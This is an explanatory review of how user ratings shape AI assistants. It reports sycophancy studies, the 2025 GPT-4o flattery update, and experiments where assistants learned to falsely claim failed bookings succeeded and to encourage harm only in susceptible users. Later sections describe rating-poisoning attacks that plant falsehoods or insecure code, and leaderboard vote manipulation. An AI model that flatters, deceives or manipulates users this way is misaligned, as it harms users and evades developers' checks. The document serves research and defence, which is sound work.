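The participants weren't necessarily wrong. Those with the panels spent 28 minutes on the first brief, while the others spent 16. A busy person might reasonably decide that a slightly better brief isn't worth another 12 minutes and call the quicker assistant more helpful. But she would need to know how much better the brief was. Participants wrote each brief only once, so they felt the extra effort but could only guess what it had achieved. Users who rate a single answer have the same difficulty.

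In another experiment, ratings changed while the quality of the work apparently did not. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave one model different instructions and had 198 people use it for feedback on two emails they had written, and another 200 discuss policy questions with it. In a test where a simulated user kept pushing for a wrong answer, the model answered correctly 81.9% of the time when told to put accuracy before agreement, compared with 59.6% without special instructions. Participants found the more accurate version less respectful and less satisfying. The quality of the final emails did not differ significantly between versions, but that result can't rule out a small difference, and an email about noisy neighbours gives a model few chances to show that it is accurate.

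Ratings may also be unrelated to the benefit a tool is meant to provide. In *Supporting Without Taking Over* (2026), people wrote about gratitude with help from AI prompts that they could rate. Among 110 participants who rated at least one prompt, the share of likes had no significant relationship with changes in life satisfaction or mood. But this is weak evidence, because participants liked about 87% of the prompts they rated, which left little variation to compare.

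### Asking again later

Asking users to rate a conversation some time after it ends can let them take its consequences into account. Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, built a browser extension that asks people to rate each conversation with an assistant as soon as the conversation ends. If they later open an email that resembles the conversation, such as a booking confirmation after a chat about travel, the extension shows them the conversation again and asks whether they would change their ratings.

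Eight people used it for two weeks, and it recorded 182 conversations. Participants rated 71 of them twice, on average 44 hours apart. Trust ratings changed in 40 conversations and fell in 32 of those. Accuracy ratings changed in 23 and fell in 20. One participant, certain that ChatGPT had described a workplace policy correctly, told her colleagues about it, and one of them told her it had been repealed. Another found an AI-written recipe useful until she cooked it. She needed help from YouTube and ended up with less food than she expected.

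The drop in trust was the only significant change (p = 0.045), and it wouldn't be significant after correcting for testing five qualities. The 71 conversations also came from only eight people, so, like Meta's prompts, they aren't independent. Asking people whether they would change a rating may encourage them to change it. The study shows that delayed ratings can capture something new, but not how often they would differ from immediate ones.

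The extension also missed conversations on phones, and it prompted users for a second rating only when it found a matching email in Gmail. A developer could avoid these gaps by choosing conversations at random and asking users about them a week later, although some users would ignore the request and others would have forgotten the details. Waiting also delays training, and a newer model may have replaced the one that gave the answer by the time the second rating arrives. Some researchers have tried to avoid the wait by training on simulated hindsight.

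Delaying the rating, even for a long time, helps only if the user discovers what went wrong before giving it. If the assistant gives her a plausible but wrong total and nobody checks it, she will be as satisfied after a year as she was on the first day.

### Task success

A more direct approach is to measure whether users accomplished what they set out to do. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) puts this ahead of time spent or clicks. Success is easy to check for some tasks, such as writing a program that has to pass a set of tests. For most others, a developer has to ask the user or infer success from the conversation, which has the same problems as ratings and implicit feedback.

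People can also misjudge their own results. Kewenig and colleagues cite a study in which experienced programmers believed that AI had sped up their work when it had slowed them down.

Success at the immediate task may also conflict with a larger goal. A student who asks for help with an essay may want to finish it by midnight, but she is taking the course to learn. According to the same review of earlier research, AI tended to improve students' performance while they had access to it and to impair their performance afterward. In the Microsoft experiment itself, every participant in the analysis submitted both briefs, so counting finished tasks would have shown no difference between the groups.

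Users sometimes regret getting what they asked for. *Who's in Charge?*, a study of Claude conversations co-authored by Anthropic, describes about 50 cases where people sent partners, relatives or love interests messages that the assistant had drafted or coached. Many soon regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". A developer who treated sending a message as a sign of success would have counted these cases as successes.

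### Return visits

OpenAI also tracks whether people come back daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that ChatGPT is useful enough to return to. Unlike ratings, return visits cover everyone, including people who never click a button, and give users time to notice that an answer was bad. When Microsoft made Bing's search results less relevant for an experiment, people worked harder to refine their searches, which could look like greater engagement, but they gradually lost confidence and came back less often.

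Return visits are slow to measure, however. Sigerson and colleagues report that on social media, a change in ranking can take around a month to reach half of its long-term effect on daily use. The Meta researchers also warn that retention is much harder for a reward model to predict than hearts. It is also hard to credit retention to any one answer, because a user's decision to return may depend on dozens of answers, her workload and the price of a subscription.

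Satisfied users do not always return. A tenant who recovers her deposit with an assistant's help may not need it again for months, while someone whose problem is still unsolved may return every day. A developer who rewards return visits without knowing what users needed could favour an assistant that solves problems one piece at a time.

The more serious objection is that people also return to things they can't easily stop using. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers who relied too heavily on AI companions, includes a user who reported using a companion almost every day while giving up sleep, schoolwork and contact with people. If daily use were the measure of success, this would count as a very good result.

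An assistant trained to increase return visits could learn to encourage such dependence without anyone intending it. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026), on chatbots for mental health support, calls attachment a predictable consequence of optimising for warmth, responsiveness and continued engagement. Some companion apps already pressure people who try to leave. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites an audit of five major platforms, all of which responded to such attempts with emotionally manipulative messages, such as "I exist solely for you, remember?" *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) adds that companion platforms are developing ways to charge for interaction, such as message limits. This evidence comes from companion products and doesn't show that general assistants behave the same way, but the incentive exists wherever a company profits from use.

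OpenAI argues that its goals match its users', because people whom ChatGPT helps will want it to do more for them. The goals do match for people who return because ChatGPT is useful, but a user who is dependent on it can bring in just as much money.

Combining return visits with ratings doesn't solve the problem, because dependent users may give good ratings too. *Who's in Charge?* looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Those with moderate or severe potential to do so got a thumbs-up more often than rated conversations overall. The study also describes people who asked Claude what to do before almost every action, including whether to shower or eat first, and who kept returning after saying they would act on their own. Severe cases were rare. The most common type, distortion of beliefs about reality, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand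 conversations. An A/B test that compares only averages could easily miss an increase in such cases, or record it as a small improvement in retention and approval.

A developer who uses retention as a goal therefore needs a separate check for dependence, because visit counts don't measure it. The study of teenagers defined dependence by what the companion had displaced, not by how often the teenagers used it. A company could ask a random sample of its most frequent users whether they want to use the assistant less, and whether it is taking time away from sleep, work or other people. If more users say yes under a new version, the company should hold back the release even if return visits have gone up.

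## Why does training on approval produce flattery, and what reduces it?

Users may give high ratings to an assistant that flatters them or that they depend on in a harmful way. Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests. A sycophantic assistant may agree with a false claim, praise a weak essay, or abandon a correct answer as soon as the user objects. If raters even slightly prefer such answers to honest ones, training on their approval can make sycophancy far more common than the size of that preference would suggest.

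### How a small preference grows

Suppose a user writes that antibiotics will clear up her cold. The assistant could agree or explain that antibiotics don't work on viruses. If raters prefer the agreeing answer 55% of the time, a reward model trained on their choices will score it log(0.55 / 0.45) ≈ 0.2 points higher, and reinforcement learning will then magnify this small gap.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, calculate the result for ideal training with the usual penalty for drifting from the original model. Such training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(k × reward), then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. The number k measures how hard the training pushes, and a weaker penalty means a larger k. If all agreeing answers have the same reward, and all correcting answers do too, this becomes

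odds of agreeing after training = odds of agreeing before × e^(k × reward gap)

Suppose the assistant agreed with the claim about antibiotics in 20% of its answers before training:

| k | Answers that agree |
|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 20% |
| 1 | 23% |
| 5 | 41% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 20 | 93% |

Raters prefer the agreeing answer 55% of the time in every row. In DPO, multiplying g by 0.1 corresponds to k = 10. The starting point also matters. If the assistant initially agreed in only one of every thousand answers, k = 10 would raise that to about seven.

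In practice, scores vary within each group, and strong training can then have the opposite effect to weak training. Suppose every correcting answer scores 1, while 95% of agreeing answers score 0 and the other 5%, which are unusually persuasive, score 2. Agreeing answers average only 0.1. At k = 1, training reduces their share from 20% to 11%. At k = 5, it raises their share to 65% because it strongly favors the few persuasive ones. A developer who looked only at average scores would expect training to make the assistant more honest.

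Only comparisons between an agreeing and a correcting answer can create the gap in reward between them. The gap depends on the average log-odds that the agreeing answer wins, so a few clear defeats can outweigh many narrow wins. If agreeing answers win 55% of the time in 90% of these pairs, but only 5% of the time in the remaining 10%, where the error is obvious, the average is −0.11 and the reward model scores correction higher. A reward model can also learn to give higher scores to whichever side of a debate the user is on, rather than always to the same side.

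To find out how often reward models favour agreement, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added a user's wrong suggestion or unfounded objection. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. The answers that endorsed the mistake scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of prompts. The researchers then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the highest-scoring one. Choosing from more candidates made the result more sycophantic on the prompts where agreement had scored higher, and less sycophantic on the others.

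Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that the bias is strongest when people rate answers to their own prompts, as users always do. A rater who believes the mistake in a prompt will see a correction as an error.

### What raters reward

Early evidence came from annotators' choices in 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's helpfulness data, which Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) analysed in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. GPT-4 compared the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and a regression estimated how much each feature affected the annotators' choices when the others were equal. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, and truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen. No feature changed that probability by more than about six percentage points. A six-point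 shift, from 50% to 56%, corresponds to a reward gap of 0.24, close to the one in the antibiotics example.

The researchers also tested the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. They wrote prompts in which users stated one of 266 misconceptions, and compared the reward model's scores for answers that agreed with the user and answers that corrected the user. The agreeing answer scored higher than a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. Corrections that explained why the user was wrong usually scored higher than the agreeing answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing answer scored higher 45% of the time. The agreeing answers were unusually persuasive, since the researchers had picked each from 4,096 attempts. Even so, the results suggest that an assistant loses less approval by correcting people if it explains why they are wrong.

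Questions about personal conduct often have no factual answer to check. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and models from Anthropic, Google and Meta, on such questions. On average, the models endorsed what users had done or planned to do 49% more often than people did. On 2,000 Reddit posts where forum members had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models took the writer's side 51% of the time. On statements about harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature, they endorsed the act in 47% of the answers that took a clear position.

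Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read an answer that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with an assistant for eight turns. Participants rated the sycophantic answers 9–15% higher in quality and were 13% more willing to return to the assistant. They also became more convinced they were in the right (by 25% in the live conversations) and less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship (by 10%).

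The quality ratings show why a developer who trains on approval should expect more flattery. The size of the difference may not be the same in ordinary use, because the experiments compared endorsement with disapproval and had no neutral answer. The researchers had found that people often read neutral answers as approval. Participants also described sycophantic assistants as "objective" or "fair", so asking raters to reward objectivity might not help. In one of the experiments, making the answers warmer or more machine-like had no significant effect on how right participants felt they were, so removing compliments and exclamation marks may not remove the harmful part of sycophancy.

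### Other sources of flattery

Training on approval is not the only cause of flattery. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of models from five families, taken from different stages of training. Base models seldom gave up a stated answer when the user objected, but every version with further training did. When the user proposed a different answer, most of the further-trained versions gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones. The further training included both fine-tuning on example answers and training on preferences, so the result doesn't isolate approval as the cause.

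Sharma and colleagues likewise found that Claude 2 was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning. During reinforcement learning, it became more likely to praise arguments that users said they liked and to repeat users' mistakes about who had written a poem. But when they used the same reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers from another model, these repeated mistakes became less common. The effect of a reward on sycophancy therefore depends on the model and the training method as well as on what raters prefer.

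### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI began releasing its update to GPT-4o on Thursday, April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions late that night, and on Monday, April 28, it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

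Before release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the users who tried it in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were concerned about its tone and style and did not explicitly flag sycophancy. Staff had discussed that risk for some time, yet the release process had no test for it. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions than to the testers' unease, and later called this the wrong decision.

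The update introduced a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, but it also included changes involving memory and fresher data, among others, so the case does not show the effect of that reward alone. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believes that together they weakened its main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It added that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers and probably amplified the shift, and that memory can make sycophancy worse in some cases.

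OpenAI employees emphasised different causes. According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, the model designer Aidan McLaughlin said the update had launched with a system message that had unintended effects. Joanne Jang, the head of model behaviour, said the company "didn't bake in enough nuance" when it incorporated user feedback. To isolate the effect of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down reward, OpenAI would have had to compare the update with a version trained with every change except that reward. Its account includes no such comparison.

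Changes to the reward that are harmless individually could favor flattery when combined. Suppose the main reward scores an honest answer 0.2 points above a flattering one, and two new rewards each score the flattering one 0.3 points higher. If a developer adds one of them and gives it a quarter of the total weight, the honest answer still leads by 0.75 × 0.2 − 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.075. If the developer adds both, each with a quarter of the weight, the flattering answer leads by 0.5 × 0.3 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.05.

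Users' preferences had also shaped GPT-4o before April. In *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (*Wall Street Journal*), Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) report that OpenAI had trained the model on users' choices between two answers, which it requested millions of times a day. Versions trained heavily on these choices hardly improved on internal tests of science and reasoning, but did very well on Arena and significantly increased the number of daily users. Engineers kept relying on such signals in later updates, although some staff had warned that overusing them could make the model unsafe. The reporters blame user feedback for the sycophancy more directly than OpenAI does, but their account of the training comes from unnamed people who worked on the model.

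Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee, welcomed the company's explanation but wrote that including thumbs-up data at all was risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong. OpenAI had defended the ratings in that explanation as "often useful" because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but this doesn't address Lowe's concern about thumbs-up data.

### Flattering only some users

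OpenAI noticed GPT-4o's flattery within days, partly because so many users saw it. An assistant that misled only a few susceptible users would be much harder to catch. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) shows that training on ratings can produce such an assistant.

They used simulated users, since repeatedly training a model on real people's ratings would have been expensive and, in these settings, ethically doubtful. The assistant was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its answers. The researchers trained the assistant on the ratings with KTO, collected new conversations and repeated the cycle. Within a few rounds it had learned harmful behaviour in four settings:

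- In conversations resembling therapy, users wanted approval for drug use, violence or theft, and the assistant learned to encourage them.
- When a booking failed, users couldn't see the error and tended to react badly if the assistant mentioned it. The assistant learned to say that the booking had succeeded.
- When users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, the assistant learned to leave out the drawbacks. In this simulation, users who went ahead had a good experience and gave better ratings afterwards, which the researchers concede is unrealistic.
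- When users asked political questions, the assistant learned to agree strongly with even the most extreme views.

In the first version of the experiment, all users rewarded this behaviour. The researchers then made only 2% of the users in the therapy setting susceptible, and gave them descriptions suggesting they were gullible or too dependent on the assistant. The assistant learned to encourage harmful behaviour in these users while giving the others appropriate advice. It also learned to do this when the descriptions did not say the users were gullible.

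Training on approval favours an assistant that encourages only susceptible users. Suppose 2% of users are susceptible, and they approve of encouragement 90% of the time and of caution 20% of the time, while everyone else approves of encouragement 10% of the time and of caution 80%. An assistant that is always cautious gets approval 78.8% of the time, one that always encourages gets it 11.6% of the time, and one that encourages only the susceptible users gets it 80.2% of the time. In an A/B test, the last would look like a small improvement over constant caution. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users in late 2025, and 2% of that is 16 million people.

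Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. First, they mixed standard safety data into each round of training. Even when this made up 75% of the data, it did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, though it improved the model's scores on safety tests. Second, they had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training. They tried giving it a general instruction, a list of principles, or a five-point scale of harm, and they also tried using the rejected answers as negative examples. Filtering often helped, but none of the four versions was clearly best. In the booking setting, the assistant stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk users out of travelling, which the filter was less likely to detect. For example, it asked users whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. In the therapy setting, the assistant learned harmful behaviour from borderline conversations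 that the filter had not removed.

Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change after training, and they showed no difference at all when 2% of users were susceptible. Reading the model's reasoning would not have been a reliable check either, because when Williams and colleagues had it reason in writing before answering, it almost always justified harmful answers as good for the user.

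The experiment doesn't show how many real users would reward such behaviour. The models were also small by current standards, although the same problems appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. The important finding is that a model can learn to tell users apart by how they rate. This is harder when annotators give the ratings, because the model usually knows nothing about them unless they hold the conversations themselves, as they did for the Anthropic data that Sharma and colleagues analysed.

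### Why correcting the ratings doesn't solve this

The corrections for strictness and low response remove differences between raters, or between raters and everyone else, but they cannot remove a preference that most users share. Suppose both strict and generous users give five extra points to answers that agree with them. Subtracting each user's offset puts their ratings on the same scale, but the agreeing answers keep the extra five points. If 55% of all users prefer the agreeing answer, perfect weighting will recover that 55%, and more ratings will only measure it more precisely. Shapira and colleagues describe sycophancy as a feature of people's preferences rather than a failure to model them.

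Checking raters against each other can increase flattery. If most raters favour responses that agree with the user, a developer who discards raters for departing from the majority will lose those who reward honest corrections. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk make a similar point about annotators whose shared working conditions bias them in the same direction.

Majority votes magnify whichever preference is more common. If each rater independently has a 55% chance of choosing the answer that agrees with the user, a majority of five will choose it 59% of the time. With a 45% chance, the majority will choose it 41% of the time. So adding raters helps only when most people already prefer the honest answer.

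Corrections can still reduce a bias that is concentrated in one group. If a minority of users reward flattery and also rate more often than others, weighting ratings by response propensity reduces their influence on the average reward, but the assistant can still learn to treat those users differently.

### Giving approval less weight

The simplest remedy is to give user approval a smaller share of the total reward. In the antibiotics example, suppose the other rewards are the same for both answers and the approval reward is 0.3 higher for the agreeing one. At k = 10, an approval weight of 0.3 raises the share of agreeing answers from 20% to 38%, while a weight of 0.05 raises it to only 23%. Meta's experiment with heart reactions is consistent with this, since the higher weight produced more unwanted goodbyes and a larger drop in helpfulness.

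A small weight doesn't guarantee safety, though. The other rewards have to oppose flattery wherever users like it, and there may be no reward that does so when a user asks about a quarrel with a sister. The failure of the 75% safety mixture is another warning. That experiment diluted the training data rather than reducing the weight of a reward, but both methods rely on good training to outweigh a bad incentive. The incentive remains in any situation where users reward bad behaviour and the good training doesn't cover it.

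### Penalising agreement

A developer can also subtract points when the assistant endorses a false belief:

corrected reward = reward − λ × agreement

Here agreement is 1 if the answer endorses the user's false belief and 0 otherwise. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest λ that keeps training from increasing sycophancy. In the simple antibiotics example, this λ equals the reward gap of 0.2, and the assistant continues to agree in 20% of its answers however large k is. Reducing that rate requires a larger penalty.

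Shapira and colleagues tested the formula only in theory. They report that Papadatos and Freedman (2024) reduced sycophancy by subtracting a similar signal when selecting answers, but nobody has measured whether the smallest penalty preserves more of the benefits of training than a cruder one. The developer also needs to detect endorsement reliably, even when it is only implied, or the assistant can learn forms of flattery that the detector misses, as the booking assistant did with its filter. And the developer needs to know that the user's belief is false, because penalising agreement on every prompt would teach the assistant to contradict people who are right.

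Another option, which takes less work, is to change the reward model's input. Sharma and colleagues added a request for truthful answers to the start of the conversation before scoring answers with the Claude 2 reward model. Selecting answers this way produced less sycophancy than using the ordinary reward model, but the results were still well short of ideal. For the hardest misconceptions, the researchers also had a model that was told to flatter write 4,096 answers, then kept the highest-scoring one. The ordinary reward model selected a sycophantic answer for about 75% of these misconceptions, compared with about 25% for a perfect judge of truth.

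### Using only thumbs-down

Lowe objected to thumbs-up and OpenAI defended thumbs-down, so a developer might keep the complaints and drop the praise. None of the studies described here tested whether this reduces sycophancy, and there are reasons to doubt it. If 3% of users click thumbs-down when the assistant corrects them and 1% do when it agrees, a reward that only penalises predicted thumbs-down still favours agreement. In the booking simulation, the assistant learned to lie because users reacted badly when it admitted failure. Users also complain about justified refusals. KTO produced meaningless text when it had almost no good answers to learn from.

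Thumbs-down is safer as a prompt for someone to check the answer than as a reward.

### Showing raters what happened next

Raters might judge flattery more harshly if they knew its consequences. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested this with a simulated shop. A chatbot could see every product's features, while the customer, played by a language model, had to ask about them. In one version, the customer rated the conversation immediately after deciding what to buy. In the other, it first learned whether the product met its needs.

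Chatbots trained on immediate ratings earned rising satisfaction scores while serving customers worse. One told a customer who needed an 8K television that two of the models were 8K, when none were. Rating with hindsight, after a simulated outcome, removes the incentive to make such false claims because the outcome depends on the product, not on what the chatbot said about it.

The researchers then had 200 people shop with a chatbot trained in one of the two ways. Utility was −1 for buying a product that didn't meet the stated need and 0 for buying nothing. For buying a suitable product, it was the lowest price among the suitable options divided by the price paid.

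| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

An A/B test based on immediate ratings would have shown almost no difference between the two chatbots, even though one left its customers worse off than if they had bought nothing.

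This is good evidence that timing matters, but the task suited the method because a table of features settled whether each purchase was a success. Training an assistant to advise someone on a quarrel would require simulating how the other person will react, and if the model wrongly predicted that the quarrel would end well, the hindsight would be misleading. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that more complicated situations will need other forms of simulation. The chatbots were also small, with 7 or 8 billion parameters. On a separate test of sycophancy, where lower is better, the original model scored 0.685, the one trained on immediate ratings 0.700 and the one trained with hindsight 0.667, so most of the benefit didn't carry over.

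### Testing for flattery before release

After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to give testers' impressions more weight and to let some users try certain versions early. These steps address the failure of April 2025, when the company had no measurement to weigh against users' approval.

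Tests for sycophancy have to cover more than one kind. Many use factual questions and check whether the model changes its answer when the user objects. Cheng and colleagues point out that an assistant can pass such tests and still flatter. If a user says "I think I did something wrong" and the assistant replies that she did what was right for her, it has disagreed with her statement but still validated her. The Reddit posts they use offer one way to measure this, although the forum's verdicts reflect its members' norms. Yao and colleagues distinguish two sycophantic behaviours with different origins, so training that fixes one may not fix the other.

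Flattery aimed at a small group needs a different test. The developer can give the assistant the same request from two users who differ only in their background or in what the assistant's memory contains about them, and compare the answers. Williams and colleagues used pairs like this to show how their model treated susceptible users. They also recommend inspecting answers to the kinds of prompts used in training, because general tests may never trigger the behavior the model learned from them. Only the developer can do this, since outsiders don't have the training prompts.

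### What OpenAI has said since

OpenAI has continued to use user feedback. It told the *Wall Street Journal* in 2025 that it had adjusted its training to keep user feedback from becoming too powerful, and a spokeswoman said the company balances it with expert review, safety systems and extensive testing. In these statements, OpenAI did not say how much weight it gives user feedback.

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it described the model as "less effusively agreeable" than GPT-4o. Many users complained that it was cold, and the company restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. That December, Schechner and colleagues report, chief executive Sam Altman told staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals", and gave reaching the top of Arena as an example. Arena voters, like ChatGPT users, judge answers to their own prompts, so a model can rise in the ranking by agreeing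 with them.

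## Can people distort an assistant by rating it dishonestly?

Training on approval can produce flattery even when every user rates sincerely. But some users click without thinking, trolls sabotage the assistant for fun, and organised groups may try to change what it tells everyone.

The harm depends largely on how concentrated the false ratings are. Suppose users approve of answer A 80% of the time and answer B 60% of the time. If a tenth of the clicks are careless and random, the rates become 77% and 59%. If that tenth comes from trolls who click the opposite of what they think, the rates become 74% and 58%. The gap narrows, but A still leads in both cases. An organised group can aim all its clicks at one question, such as whether a certain supplement is safe. Its clicks may outnumber the honest ratings on that question, even if they are a tiny share of the total.

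Honest people differ in strictness, so a harsh rating isn't necessarily dishonest. Praise for a harmful answer may also be sincere. Users in a study by Liu and colleagues praised a model for breaking its rules, and they probably meant it.

### Why user ratings are easier to fake

A company knows who its annotators are, chooses what they judge, and can test them or stop paying them. When Meta's researchers hired crowdworkers to judge chatbot conversations, the workers had to pass a qualification test and then judge a conversation for which the researchers already knew the correct answer. The researchers discarded all the work of anyone who got it wrong, and took a majority vote of three workers on each message. Users of an assistant face no such test, can often open several accounts, and choose the question as well as the rating.

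Because few people rate answers, each false rating also counts for more. Google's programmers gave Cider Chat only about 200 ratings, so adding 100 false ones would have made a third of the total false. If the programmers had rated all 36,000 turns, those 100 would have made up only 0.3%.

An obscure topic may have no honest ratings. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022) point out in *Robust Sparse Voting* that a single malicious voter can then set the score.

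### Meta's experiments with trolls

In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) tested how well a model learns to classify messages as safe or unsafe when half of its teachers are trolls. They assigned 200 messages written by crowdworkers to simulated users, about ten to each, and falsified some of the labels.

They then tried to filter out the false labels. They trained a classifier on part of the data, compared its predictions with the labels in the rest, and removed the labels that didn't match. A stricter version also removed every label from users who disagreed with the classifier too often. The table shows the final error rates. Random guessing would give 50%.

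| Behaviour of the trolls | No filter | Remove suspicious labels | Also remove suspicious users | Remove all trolls' data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trolls | 4% | 5% | 5% | 4% |
| Reverse 80% of labels | 31% | 19% | 12% | 8% |
| Label carelessly | 16% | 8% | 8% | 6% |
| Call everything safe | 21% | 20% | 10% | 6% |
| Write only subtle abuse and call it safe | 21% | 31% | 28% | 5% |

Looking at a user's whole record helped because trolls tend to offend repeatedly. But both filters made things worse when trolls wrote only subtle abuse and labelled it safe. Ju and colleagues suggest this happened partly because the data contained no correctly labelled examples of such messages. An organised campaign on an obscure topic could create the same problem, since the classifier would have learned about that topic mainly from the campaign.

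They also tested their approach on 527 messages sent to BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta opened to adults in the United States in August 2022. Detection again improved when the approach considered each user's other messages. However, these users had not labelled anything, so the test measured how well the approach found bad messages rather than false ratings.

In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) then used the chatbot's real ratings to train a successor, BlenderBot 3x. About 30% of participants had held adversarial or toxic conversations. A small trial before the launch publicity had attracted much less of this behaviour, so the share depends heavily on the circumstances.

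Users who were rude to the assistant could still rate it honestly. Crowdworkers judged 91.7% of the liked messages in ordinary conversations to be good, compared with 84.8% of the unrated ones. In adversarial conversations the figures were 80.9% and 76.6%, so a like there was still informative, though less so. Of the messages users marked as off topic, crowdworkers judged only 38.8% to be good in ordinary conversations and 35.6% in adversarial ones.

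A reward model trained on 94,428 user reactions predicted crowdworkers' judgements with 80.7% accuracy. Removing users whose ratings often disagreed with the model's predictions raised this to 82.0%. A model trained on only 22,928 crowdworker judgements reached 88.8%, and combining those with the filtered user ratings gave 89.2%. The test favoured the crowdworkers' data, because crowdworkers also supplied the correct answers. Even so, filtering closed little of the gap between the user-trained and crowdworker-trained models, which suggests that trolls were not the main reason for it.

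In the final comparison, crowdworkers judged 94.4% of BlenderBot 3x's answers good, compared with 85.3% for its predecessor. Xu and colleagues trained the reward model behind this gain on data from crowdworkers and safety datasets as well as from users, and they discarded positive examples from users who had sent unsafe messages. The result shows that a developer can use data from a public that includes trolls, but it does not show that unfiltered ratings would have been enough.

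### Teaching a model false facts

Trolls of this kind mostly make a model worse in general. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) asked whether a user could use ratings to plant a specific falsehood. In their simulation, the attacker could write prompts and rate answers, but could not write the answers or access the training system.

The researchers trained models with 7 billion parameters, mostly with KTO, on 2,000 rated answers, 10% of which came from the attacker. After training, the main model chose a false statement about an invented animal in 65% of multiple-choice questions, up from 5%. For false financial news, the share rose from 34% to 81%. The model also wrote insecure code in 60% of open-ended programming tasks. Its score on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so a developer who relied on such tests would not have noticed the attack.

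Adding honest ratings did little to weaken the attack. With 100 malicious examples among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false news 73% of the time. Hillel and colleagues suggest this is because the malicious examples all push in one direction, while ordinary ratings concern other subjects and so don't counteract them.

The effect was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. With the usual amounts of data, it reverted to its original knowledge about the invented animal and the news. Even when half of 10,000 examples were malicious, it gave the false answer only 16% of the time. The attack also seems to have been weaker with DPO. The researchers report effects of 11% on multiple-choice questions and 5% on open-ended ones, though they call the results comparable.

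The experiment assumes that a developer trains directly on users' ratings without checking them, but real products use ratings differently. OpenAI's thumbs-based reward for GPT-4o was one of several. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), on Meta's conversational characters, describes an even smaller role for ratings. The developers judged models that predict user reactions too easy to exploit as a direct reward, so they used these models only as additional scores for ranking candidate answers. An attacker would then have to outweigh the other scores, and could only promote answers that the model had already written. Hillel and colleagues could not test the safeguards of commercial systems, so they demonstrated a weakness in the training method but not a successful attack on a product.

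### Campaigns in 2026

The organised campaigns that journalists documented in 2026 used web posts instead of rating buttons. Koebler (2026), in *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*, reports that peptide sellers flooded a Reddit forum with posts to influence what AI systems say. AdNews' *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (2026) describes a Reddit group with 46,000 followers devoted to feeding such systems false content. DuckDuckGo's AI search summary once repeated the claim that Donald Trump had died of rabies. These groups also have a motive to falsify ratings, which outsiders would find harder to detect because ratings, unlike web posts, are not public.

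Public votes on models are also open to manipulation. In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) used more than 100,000 real votes from Arena to simulate dishonest voting. Manipulating under 2% of the votes could raise many models by two or three places, and manipulating about 10% could raise some by as many as 20. Manipulating votes on other models helped too, because a model's rank depends on how its competitors do. This affects rankings, not training, but a company that aims for a high Arena rank could be misled about which version to release.

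### Limiting each user's influence

The simplest defence is to cap the number of ratings that count from each account. Suppose 1,000 honest users each rate an answer about a supplement once, and 600 approve. An attacker then adds 500 thumbs-down:

| Source of the false ratings | Approval without a cap | Approval with a cap of five per account |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 60% |
| One account, 500 ratings | 40% | 59.7% |
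| 100 accounts, five ratings each | 40% | 40% |

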